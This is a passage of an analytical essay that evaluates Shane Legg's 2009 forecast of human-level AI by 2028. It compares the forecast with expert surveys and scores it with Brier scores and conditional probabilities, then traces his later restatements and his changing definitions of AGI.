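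Legg correctly predicted that public concern about advanced AI would grow, but only after a delay. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the risks a respectable subject in 2014, and well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking repeated the warning. The risks became a regular concern of governments only in 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. In his June 2011 answers, Legg said he expected a delay because the serious study of AGI risks would remain fringe until people took the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes more seriously.

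He did worse in the comments under *The Teenies*, where he guessed that machine translation and face recognition would improve but remain limited to uses where errors weren't very important. He reasoned that removing the last few percent of errors might take something close to AGI. This was roughly right for translation, since people still hired human translators for contracts in 2019. It was wrong for face recognition, which by then unlocked phones, approved payments and checked passports at airports. Engineers had made it reliable enough for those jobs without anything like AGI.

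Outside AI, he was right about phones that work as wallets and about China's economy catching up with America's, but wrong that Britain and France would drop out of the ten largest economies.

### The Halloween scenario

Legg ended his talk on Halloween 2009 with a scenario for the early 2020s. It assumed, among other things, that desktop computers would reach petaFLOPS speeds and that the brain's reward system would be well understood, neither of which happened on time. According to Wood, Legg drew two conclusions about AI research and added a warning about safety.

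His first conclusion was that "many research groups will be working on brain-like AGI architectures". This is too vague to mark. By 2023 many companies were combining prediction with reward learning, much as in Legg's outline of the brain. That could count as a success, though a stricter marker would object that hardly any of these companies had set out to copy the brain.

The second conclusion was that some groups would show promising results and gain access to exaFLOPS supercomputers. This came true very early in the decade. In May 2020, a year after GPT-2, Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips that it had built for OpenAI. OpenAI was then using Nvidia V100 chips, which peak at about 1.25×10^14 FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10,000 of them would reach 1.25 exaFLOPS. A stricter marker would use LINPACK scores and count the prediction as missed, because Frontier was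 the only exaFLOPS machine on the TOP500 list before 2024 and it mainly served scientific research.

Training Gato, the closest thing to a proto-AGI at the time, did not require an exaflop machine. The 256 chips used had a combined peak of about 0.03 exaFLOPS, calculated from their published specifications.

Legg warned that by the early 2020s there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Friendly AI meant designing machines that would remain very safe however intelligent they became. This prediction came true. Developers had learned to make language models more helpful and less harmful by training them on human ratings, but they had no theory showing that this would keep working for much more capable systems. In 2022 Reed and colleagues called the tools for reducing harm from agents like Gato "relatively underdeveloped".

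Predicting that nobody will solve a hard problem is fairly safe, but Legg also said why he expected the attempt to fail. *2009 shane legg funding safe agi* quotes a post in which he criticised the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for relying on one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought this approach meant "almost certain failure" and proposed an organisation that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Competition between teams produced much more capable AI, but by the end of 2023 it hadn't produced the missing theory either.

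The scenario frightened Wood because researchers would develop almost human-level algorithms on desktop computers and then run them on machines a thousand times faster, where superintelligence might suddenly appear. That had not happened by the end of 2023. The most capable models needed enormous computers from the start, so no team had a nearly human-level program on a desktop that it could move to a bigger machine.

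## Comparing the forecast with others

Comparing Legg's forecast with other people's shows how unusual it was, and how much credit he would deserve if human-level AI arrived in 2028. Being right would make him look like a very good forecaster even if he had borrowed the date from someone else or been lucky.

### Forecasts from around 2009

If Legg borrowed his forecast from anyone, it was most likely Kurzweil, whose book prompted it. One of Kurzweil's "key (and consistent) predictions" is that a computer will pass the Turing test, by passing for a human in conversation, by 2029. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes this as a prediction that can be checked without rewording. Kurzweil's date is a deadline for one test, while Legg's 2025 is the most likely year for general intelligence. Still, the curve on Legg's blog gives a 68% chance of human-level AGI by the end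 of 2029, so someone who had only read Kurzweil could have reached a similar view without studying supercomputers or neuroscience.

Tim Tyler's curve, which also peaks around 2025, dates from October 2008, fourteen months before Legg's post. Tyler thought hardware set only a lower bound on the date, and he rejected estimates of the remaining difficulty based on genome size or the pace of evolution. He preferred to plot machines' scores on tests such as the board game Go until they reached human level. But he doesn't show how he got from such tests to 2025, and he discusses Kurzweil's and Moravec's arguments in the same talk. Tyler and Legg were drawing on the same small literature, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

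Surveys from those years gave later dates, even among people who worked on AGI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and all but four respondents were doing AI research. They gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. The median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts.

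*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports strong disagreement among participants about both the timing and the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide the ways in which it is cleverer than a person. The participants also didn't all have the same version of the test in mind. The researchers encouraged those who asked to imagine an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might fool a judge for five minutes. Most participants agreed that an extra $100 billion a year would bring the milestones forward by only a few years, which looks doubtful now that expensive computing power has mattered so much.

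People less committed to AGI tended to be more sceptical. At AI@50, a 2006 conference, 41% of a handpicked group of academic AI researchers said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In a survey about future inventions, 26 contributors to a book on converging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, gave a median date of 2085 for AI functionally equivalent to the human brain.

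Two later surveys asked for the same three probabilities as the LessWrong questions that Legg answered in June 2011. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) questioned a small, self-selected group of conference participants. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the hundred most cited AI authors, about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

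| Forecast | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's blog curve, 2009 (calculated) | Late 2020 | End of 2026 | Mid-2036 |
| Legg's LessWrong answers, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| AGI-09 participants, Turing test, 2009 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's group, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, all groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

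Most of the other groups also thought human-level AI might come early, and their 10% dates are close to Legg's. But Legg gave unusually little probability to a long wait. His blog curve reaches 90% before any of the surveyed groups reaches 50%. He therefore can't have copied the average opinion of AI researchers, or even of AGI enthusiasts, whose median date was about thirteen years later than his, and if he copied anyone, it was Kurzweil.

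### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a date by which human-level AI was 50% likely, he used that date, and if the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint.

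Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The graphs for the two groups look almost the same, and so does the graph for 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts add anything when they predict dates for AI.

The central dates of Legg's 2009 forecast fall inside this cluster. His mode of 2025 was 16 years away, the midpoint of his 90% region, 2027, was 18 years away, and his mean of 2028 was 19 years away. The even-odds date of 2028 that he gave LessWrong in 2011 was 17 years away.

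This is fairly weak evidence against Legg. About two thirds of the experts gave dates outside the cluster, so he wasn't simply repeating what everyone else said. The comparison with failed predictions is also limited, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A 1990 prediction of AI in 2050, for example, couldn't appear in that group, however foolish it was. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that similar graphs for experts and non-experts don't show that the two groups are equally accurate.

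The joke also implies that the date recedes as the years pass, and Legg has a good defence against that charge. By his own account he had named 2025 in 1999, when it was 26 years away. He named it again in December 2011, when someone who always said twenty years would have said 2031. The usual explanation for such predictions is that twenty years is close enough to make researchers' work seem relevant, but far enough away that the prediction won't fail during their careers. That explanation fits Legg poorly, because he started his PhD in 2003 and could expect to still be working in 2025.

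Legg also doesn't fit another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this theory in general. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Legg has not pushed his date back, but that doesn't show he chose it well. If he formed the belief in 2001, as he told Patel, 2025 was then 24 years away, within the range where such forecasts usually cluster. Repeating the date later added no new evidence for it. Legg settled on 2025 before he had a doctorate in machine learning or had studied neuroscience, so the date can't have come from that expertise, though the expertise may have given him reasons to keep it. It is a little suspicious that his most likely year didn't change despite everything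 he learned over the next decade.

Armstrong and Sotala give a more general reason to distrust dates for AI. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts do well at tasks they repeat often with quick feedback, and nobody gets that practice at predicting the first human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between "grind", steady work whose pace is fairly predictable, and insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. Legg's hardware forecast was about grind, but he said the main question was finding the right algorithms. To the extent that this needed new ideas, he should have allowed for a much wider range of dates.

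### Shulman's objection to the 90%

In 2009, Carl Shulman similarly complained that Legg was too confident when other informed people disagreed. If the AGI-09 results are treated as one person's forecast, they give human-level AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2040. The chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036 can therefore be at most 50%, whereas Legg put it at 90%. If Legg had given that forecast as much weight as his own, his 90% would have dropped to 70% at most. He could keep the 90% only if he had good reason to think that he knew better than the people at the conference.

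Legg's reason was that he and the few people he had asked followed a combination of subjects that hardly anyone else did. Such rare knowledge could justify an unusual forecast, but the selection bias he conceded could be large. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to study it than people who expect it in a century. Legg went back to university because of his forecast. AI Impacts makes the same point about the AGI-09 participants, who were probably "highly selected for being optimistic". Yet even they were much less optimistic than Legg, so his acquaintances must have been an even more unusual group.

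Josh Tenenbaum, the dissenting MIT expert whom Shulman named, came from outside that circle, and Legg discounted his view because he associated him with cognitive science. When Shulman asked why he expected so little from that field and whether he had had much exposure to it, Legg said he hadn't had a lot. A few years earlier, some people had sent him papers to convince him that cognitive scientists were doing good work, but he wasn't impressed. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he describes such work as usually "shaky and speculative" and almost like philosophy. He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

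Legg may have been right that cognitive science would contribute little, since the developers of today's language models seem to have hardly used it. But this doesn't answer Shulman, because Tenenbaum could have been wrong about how to build AGI and still had good reasons to doubt that it would arrive within a particular 18-year window. Legg also dismissed an expert's disagreement partly because of his view of a field he admitted he didn't know well.

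Disagreement among experts is a reason to widen a forecast, though not necessarily to move it later. Tyler reproduces a 1997 survey of Go programmers that lists 29 people's estimates of when a program would become world champion. The answers ran from 2005 to 3000, with one person giving no date, and the median, calculated from the list, was 2097. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017, about 80 years before the median estimate. So Shulman's objection is a good one against Legg's 90%, but it doesn't show that 2028 was too early.

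### Where forecasters stand now

AI researchers as a group have moved their forecasts much closer to Legg's. Since 2016 AI Impacts has run four surveys asking them when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey, gives their answers as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the 2024 result only in September 2026. The expected wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one.

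This shift is probably the best evidence that Legg's forecast showed skill. As researchers saw more of what AI could do, they brought their date forward by 19 years, towards the one he had published in 2009. Their median is still well after 2028, but they have a record of underestimating AI. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. However, many researchers may have been reacting to the same impressive chatbots, and their shift towards Legg's date doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner.

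The wording of the question greatly affects their answers. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about doing every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports an even wider gap in the previous round, with dates of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the difference is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects and selection effects as serious limitations of expert surveys.

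Selection bias may now make these surveys less optimistic. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. Such a sample misses many people who have seen the newest systems, but also some who profit from high expectations.

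The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and skilled forecasters gives even later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey in April and May 2026, reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The survey uses a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

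The panel's question about AGI is also about whether most panelists will agree that it exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it will exist. On an earlier, similar question, the Forecasting Research Institute presented a prediction about what panelists would say in 2030 as a plain probability. Critics objected and the institute reworded the result, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

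Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and that in 2020 their median was about 50 years away. By late July 2026 the median was October 2032. Their definition of AGI has four parts, one of which requires general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours considers the robotics requirement too strict, but finds the definition too lenient in other ways because it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas.

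The earliest dates come from the newest and smallest survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. AGI already exists according to 22.3% of the researchers, and another 24.3% expected it within two years, so nearly half put its arrival no later than October 2028. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

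| Forecasters | Target | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task done better and more cheaply than by people | 2042 | Portfolio |
| The same survey | Every occupation automated | 2098 | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals in non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | Four-part test including robotics | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
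| AI researchers, October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks at a well-trained person's level | 2029 to 2031 | Playtech |

The last median is a range because the middle respondent chose "three to five years". The poll also asked for a best guess instead of a 50% date, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Since Legg never defined his target precisely, we can't say which row is the fairest comparison. His phrase "roughly human level" seems closest to the Cybernews definition, which also has the dates nearest to his.

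His forecast has also become common among people in his position. 80,000 Hours reports that in January 2025 the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. It thinks they have the best view of what is coming but are also selected for optimism and need to raise money. Legg had no company to promote in 2009, so his forecast deserves more credit than the same date from a company leader today.

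### Scoring a single event

Once 2028 is over, the Brier score introduced earlier will allow a comparison between Legg and a sceptic. Legg's blog curve, as fitted above, gave a 63% chance of human-level AGI by the end of 2028. Suppose a sceptic in 2009 gave it 15%, a little more than the 10% that Sandberg and Bostrom's group gave two years later. The score is the squared error, so lower is better:

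| Forecaster | AGI by the end of 2028 | No AGI by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's blog curve, 63% | (1 − 0.63)² = 0.14 | (0 − 0.63)² = 0.40 |
| Sceptic, 15% | (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72 | (0 − 0.15)² = 0.02 |

Legg gets a much better score than the sceptic if AGI arrives and a much worse one if it doesn't. But the better forecast may still get the worse score. If the true chance in 2009 was 50%, for example, Legg's forecast was better than the sceptic's, but he would still lose half the time. In general, his expected score is better if the true chance was above 39%, halfway between the two forecasts, but one outcome isn't enough to determine that chance.

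Whether AGI arrives by the end of 2028 will help a reader choose between Legg's forecast and the sceptic's, but it will not settle the matter. AGI by then is 4.2 times as likely on Legg's forecast (63% divided by 15%), so if it arrives, a reader who had considered the two equally credible should give Legg's a probability of 81%. If it does not arrive, that outcome is 2.3 times as likely on the sceptic's forecast (85% divided by 37%), and the same reader should give Legg's 30%.

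Even if Legg's forecast clearly beat the others, that wouldn't explain why he had been right. If forecasters in 2009 followed the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found, about a third of them named a year between 2025 and 2034. Many of these people would also be close if AGI arrived in 2028, whether they had studied the brain, read Kurzweil or simply guessed that it would take about twenty years.

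A record of many smaller predictions is more informative than a single one, because a forecaster is less likely to be lucky many times. Suppose one forecaster gets 80% of such predictions right and another guesses and gets half right. A single correct prediction is only 1.6 times as likely to come from the first forecaster as from the second, but a record of eight correct out of ten is almost 7 times as likely. This assumes that the predictions are independent and about equally hard. Legg's aren't independent, since several of them depend on the same trend in computing.

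A forecaster's reputation is a poor substitute for a track record. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared the founders of AI, who made optimistic forecasts for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who later criticised the field from outside. By every reasonable measure the founders should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus was right far more often. Armstrong and his colleagues also had volunteers mark the predictions in the Kurzweil book that inspired Legg. The predictions did surprisingly well, though Kurzweil's own marking was very inaccurate and other assessors have been much harsher.

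Judging by his interim claims, Legg seems to have foreseen the direction of AI better than its timing. He was right about reinforcement learning and well-funded AGI companies, but the exaFLOPS supercomputer, the proto-AGI and the neuroscience of reward all took longer than he predicted. Because these errors are all in the same direction, they are a better reason than the sceptics' surveys to expect AGI later than he forecast.

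## Whether the later restatements are the same forecast

Legg has kept to 2028 in the 2020s despite these delays, but he has changed his reasons and his name for the target since 2011. An even chance by 2028 is also a much bolder claim with three years left than it was with seventeen. Press reports usually treat the forecast as unchanged.

### The record after 2011

| Date | Where | What Legg gave | Target |
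|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | DeepMind's review of 2016, signed with Hassabis and Suleyman | No date; the company was a long way from real intelligence | Not defined |
| October 2023 | Interview with Patel | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do |
| December 2025 | Interview with Hannah Fry | 50% by 2028; full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI | Minimal AGI |
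| September 2026 | Interview with the Financial Times | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI |
| Late November 2026 | Press report | 65% by 2028, up from 50% | AGI, not defined further |

The 2017 review doesn't withdraw the forecast. The curve fitted to Legg's blog figures reaches a 50% chance of human-level AI ten years after the review, so he could believe the forecast and still think that DeepMind had a long way to go. The review is also weak evidence of what Legg himself believed, because it was a company statement signed by three people.

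No public statement by Legg with a date or a probability has turned up between December 31, 2011 and October 2023. He may have held to 2028 throughout that period, but nobody can check.

In 2023 he told Patel that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2028, because researchers often hit unexpected problems. He joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, even though he had only given it a 50% chance. The joke suggests that "by 2028" meant by the end of that year.

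Fry, a mathematician, interviewed Legg for Google DeepMind's own podcast. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he thought minimal AGI could arrive in roughly two years. Two years from December 2025 is the end of 2027, so this time he may have meant the start of 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the forecast and called it premature to say that AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

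The rise to 65% is the least certain entry. Inc. Russia reported it in late November 2026 without quoting Legg or saying where he announced it. The Russian phrase for the deadline could mean either "by 2028" or "before 2028". If the report is right, this is the first known change in his odds for 2028 since he gave them to LessWrong in June 2011.

Legg gave Patel the 50% without any of the conditions he had attached in 2011, such as the absence of wars and disasters. This makes the later forecast slightly stronger, because it no longer assumes that nothing goes badly wrong.

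### Different reasons for the same date

In 2009 Legg argued from the growth of computer power and from what neuroscientists had learned about the brain. When Patel asked how he had arrived at such a date so early, he gave a different explanation:

1. Kurzweil's book convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades.
2. This growth would make algorithms that could exploit both more valuable, so researchers would have a strong incentive to find them, and probably would.
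3. Better algorithms would make data and computing power more useful, which would attract investment in all three.
4. During the 2020s, developers would be able to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Big things would then start to happen that would eventually lead to AGI.

In this account, Kurzweil provided the two trends and Legg drew the conclusion about algorithms. Growing data is now central to the argument, though neither of the two 2009 arguments used it. Legg no longer used the brain to argue for the date, but he still used it to explain what language models lacked. He compared a model's context window, the text it can consider at once, to working memory, and its trained connections to what the cortex learns slowly. He said models had nothing like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day.

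On one reading, Legg was making the same argument in new words. In both 2009 and 2023 he argued that the right algorithms were still missing and that exponential growth in computing power made them easier to find. The designs he had in mind were also similar. In 2009 he wanted a powerful generative model to fill the role of the cortex, with reinforcement learning to guide its behaviour. In 2023 he said that a very good sequence predictor needed only search and a reward signal to become a general agent. He took that idea from AIXI, the subject of his thesis, so it was not new in 2023.

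In 2009 Legg was explaining why he still believed in a date he had held for years, while in 2023 he was explaining where the date had come from. He could have formed the belief for one reason and later found others.

The less generous reading is that Legg added the argument about data after seeing what worked. By October 2023, AI researchers knew that training on enormous amounts of text had produced impressive models. None of Legg's surviving forecasts up to 2011 mentions a lifetime of data as a threshold. In 2009 he also thought computer power was unlikely to be the issue any more, but in 2023 he named its continued growth as one of the main causes of progress.

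Kurzweil's book came out in 1999, so Legg could have formed the belief that year, as he wrote on his blog, or around 2001, as he told Patel. The mismatch is small, but it shows he was reconstructing his reasoning from memory, and people who do that tend to remember best the reasons that turned out well.

The part about computing power and algorithms probably goes back to the beginning, since some form of it appears in both accounts. Legg shouldn't get credit for predicting the importance of data unless an earlier record of that prediction turns up. Neuroscience seems to have mattered less to his date than the 2009 post implied. Neuroscientists missed the deadlines he had given them, but he didn't move the date, and he didn't mention the missed deadlines when he explained the date to Patel.

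Even if Legg did hold the data argument in 2001, it doesn't lead to 2028. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 80 years takes in about 900 million words. Google trained its language model BERT on about 3.3 billion words in 2018, so for text, models passed the threshold before the 2020s. Counting everything a person sees and hears would put the threshold much later. Legg himself described passing it as only the "first unlocking step", with an unknown amount of research still to do.

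### Why the same odds become bolder each year

A forecast made in 2009 spreads its probability over many years, and some of those years have now passed without AGI. Imagine 100 equally likely futures that follow the curve fitted to Legg's blog figures. AGI arrives by the end of 2028 in 63 of them, including 28 in which it arrives before late October 2023, when Patel published the interview. AGI had not arrived by then, so those 28 drop out, leaving 72. AGI arrives by the end of 2028 in 35 of the 72, or 49%.

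If F(t) is the probability that the curve gives to arrival by date t, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028, given none by date s, is:

(F(end of 2028) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

- At the end of 2025: (0.629 − 0.435) / (1 − 0.435) = 34%
- At the end of 2026: (0.629 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 25%

The chance of meeting a fixed deadline falls as years pass on any curve that gives those years some probability, not just a log-normal one. The curve's shape determines only how fast the chance falls. These percentages and those in the next table are calculated from Legg's dates, and he has not published them himself.

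| Date | Legg's stated odds | Blog curve, by the end of 2028 | Blog curve, by the start of 2028 | LessWrong curve, by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% | 49% | 40% | 30% |
| End of 2025 | 50% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% |
| Late November 2026 | 65% | 26% | 14% | 14% |

The 50% chance of AGI by 2028 that Legg gave Patel in 2023 was almost exactly what his old blog forecast implied, given that AGI hadn't yet arrived. He could have given the same answer without learning anything else about AI in the intervening fourteen years. The match depends on using the blog curve and the end of 2028, which are the better choices for dates near the centre. On the wider curve from his LessWrong answers, 50% was already too high, because that curve put more probability before 2023 and more of the rest in the 2030s and later.

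By December 2025 the same words no longer matched any of these versions. The blog curve gives a 12 to 14% chance of AGI in each of the years 2026, 2027 and 2028, provided it hasn't already arrived, which comes to about 34% over the three years. An even chance would require about 21% a year. Rounding can't explain the gap, since 34% rounded to the nearest ten is 30%.

The 2009 blog curve reached even odds in December 2026. For someone who learned only that human-level AI had not yet arrived, that date would have moved to March 2029 by the time of Patel's interview, to September 2030 by the end of 2025, and to the middle of 2031 by the end of 2026. Legg did not move his date later in this way, so he must have had other reasons for optimism or been forecasting something easier.

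He may also have been repeating a well-known number without recalculating it. For the odds to stay at exactly 50% from 2023 to September 2026, good news about AI would have had to raise them about as much as the passing time lowered them. That could happen, but a forecaster who recalculated regularly would probably have said 45% or 55% at some point. The reported jump to 65%, about ten weeks after he said he was comfortable with 50%, is consistent with his rarely reconsidering the number and changing it a lot when he does.

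### Did the target become easier?

Legg added the word "minimal" in the later interviews but kept the same target. He had told Patel that an AGI was a machine that could do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", which is nearly how he described minimal AGI to Fry two years later. So an easier target can't explain why he still said 50% in December 2025. On that definition, he had become more confident since 2023 than the passing of time alone would explain.

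The target could have become easier between 2011 and 2023, because Legg's early forecasts didn't define "roughly human level". If he had meant something like full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, his forecast has moved later. Adding three to six years to 2028 gives 2031 to 2034 for full AGI. Given no AGI by the end of 2025, the blog curve implies a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 and 77% by the end of 2034. An even chance of full AGI by those dates would make him less confident than he was in 2009.

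The December 2025 forecast is bolder than the old one if "human level" meant minimal AGI, and more cautious if it meant full AGI. Minimal AGI seems the more likely meaning. "Roughly human level" suggests an ordinary person rather than Einstein. Legg also expected many people to deny that such a machine had reached human level, which would be harder if it were producing great scientific theories.

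The distinction also explains an apparent disagreement inside DeepMind. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025, the month of the Fry interview, Hassabis still put AGI five to ten years away. That range, 2030 to 2035, is almost the same as Legg's for full AGI.

Legg's forecast has a different target from the AGI described in DeepMind's own publications, and the two are easy to confuse. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, direct the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The 50% probability Legg gave in the Financial Times that week was for minimal AGI, which requires less.

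### What could justify the higher confidence

The curve Legg drew in 2009 shows what he would believe if he had since learned only that AGI had not arrived. He has learned a great deal more, so his forecast can depart from the curve, but the evidence has to be strong enough to justify the difference. To go from 34% to 50% at the end of 2025, he needed evidence about 1.9 times as likely to appear if AGI was coming by the end of 2028 as if it wasn't. By September 2026 he needed a ratio of 2.6, and to reach 65% in late November he needed 5.2.

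The fairest test of progress is the list of weaknesses Legg gave Patel in 2023. He said that truly creative AI would need to search through possibilities as AlphaGo had, and that models should reason step by step instead of giving their first answer. He also wanted them to understand video, be more factual and have a fast, specific memory like that of the hippocampus. He saw no big obstacle to any of this. By December 2025 developers were selling models that reasoned at length before answering and could handle images, sound and video. Because Legg had named these gaps in advance, closing them is good evidence, and a ratio of 1.9 seems reasonable.

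Tom's Guide reports that in April 2026 Hassabis still listed other problems as unsolved, including memory, learning from new experience and basic errors of logic. By then, almost half the time between Patel's interview and the end of 2028 had passed. Legg had told Patel that memory would probably need a change in the models' design, so making them larger might not fix it.

Hassabis has nevertheless become much more optimistic. In May 2026 he suggested AGI might come around 2030 or sooner, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. He sees much of the same research as Legg, whose view changed similarly even though his 50% figure didn't show it. Hassabis's change is some evidence that people inside the company saw unusually fast progress in 2026. But it isn't independent evidence, and he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI seriously.

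Inc. Russia connects the rise to 65% with several scientific results in November 2026, but doesn't say that Legg gave them as his reason. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, produced with the company's model Claude. The original version had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it.

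Physicists working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also proposed a mathematical approach to quantum gravity and a new way to describe the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. Both proposals still need scrutiny. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda for such work and supply the initial strategies.

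These results are better evidence about full AGI than about minimal AGI. A system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis has surpassed almost everyone at one kind of task, but Legg told Patel that an AGI must not have gaps. The arrival of minimal AGI therefore depends on a model's weakest abilities, and a proof is little evidence of whether a model can remember what it learned last week. A model that learned an unfamiliar office job over a month without retraining would be stronger evidence of minimal AGI than a proof of another famous conjecture.

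Faster AI research would be a better reason for a higher number, because it would raise the chance of AGI in each remaining year. In Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August 2026, attributes the recent leap in its models to this help. Legg's 2023 account already described feedback loops in which better algorithms attract more computing power and data, and this would add another. However, Kavukcuoglu is promoting his own products, and AI may speed up some parts of research but not others, such as long experiments.

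Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks many of the forecasters should have made them months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace. If Legg's rise to 65% was similarly delayed, the evidence for it had been building up while he was still saying 50%, and we can infer little about what happened in November from the size of the jump.

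Mowshowitz also points out that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments decide to limit the pace of AI development. Legg told the Financial Times that a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering". Slower releases wouldn't necessarily delay research, but stricter limits could, and it isn't clear from Legg's recent odds how likely he thinks such limits are.

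## Deciding whether human-level AI has arrived

Whether Legg's odds are 50% or 65%, judging his forecast at the end of 2028 requires a way to tell if AGI exists. Legg has described his target in several ways since 2008. The descriptions differ most in how they treat a machine that is excellent at some things and poor at others, as today's AI systems are.

### Legg's definitions side by side

| Date | Term | What the machine must do | Effect of one serious weakness |
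|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, thesis | Intelligence | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Lowers the score, but strengths elsewhere can make up for it |
| 2009, blog | Roughly human-level AGI | Not defined | Unclear |
| 2023, "Levels of AGI" | Competent AGI | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Allowed |
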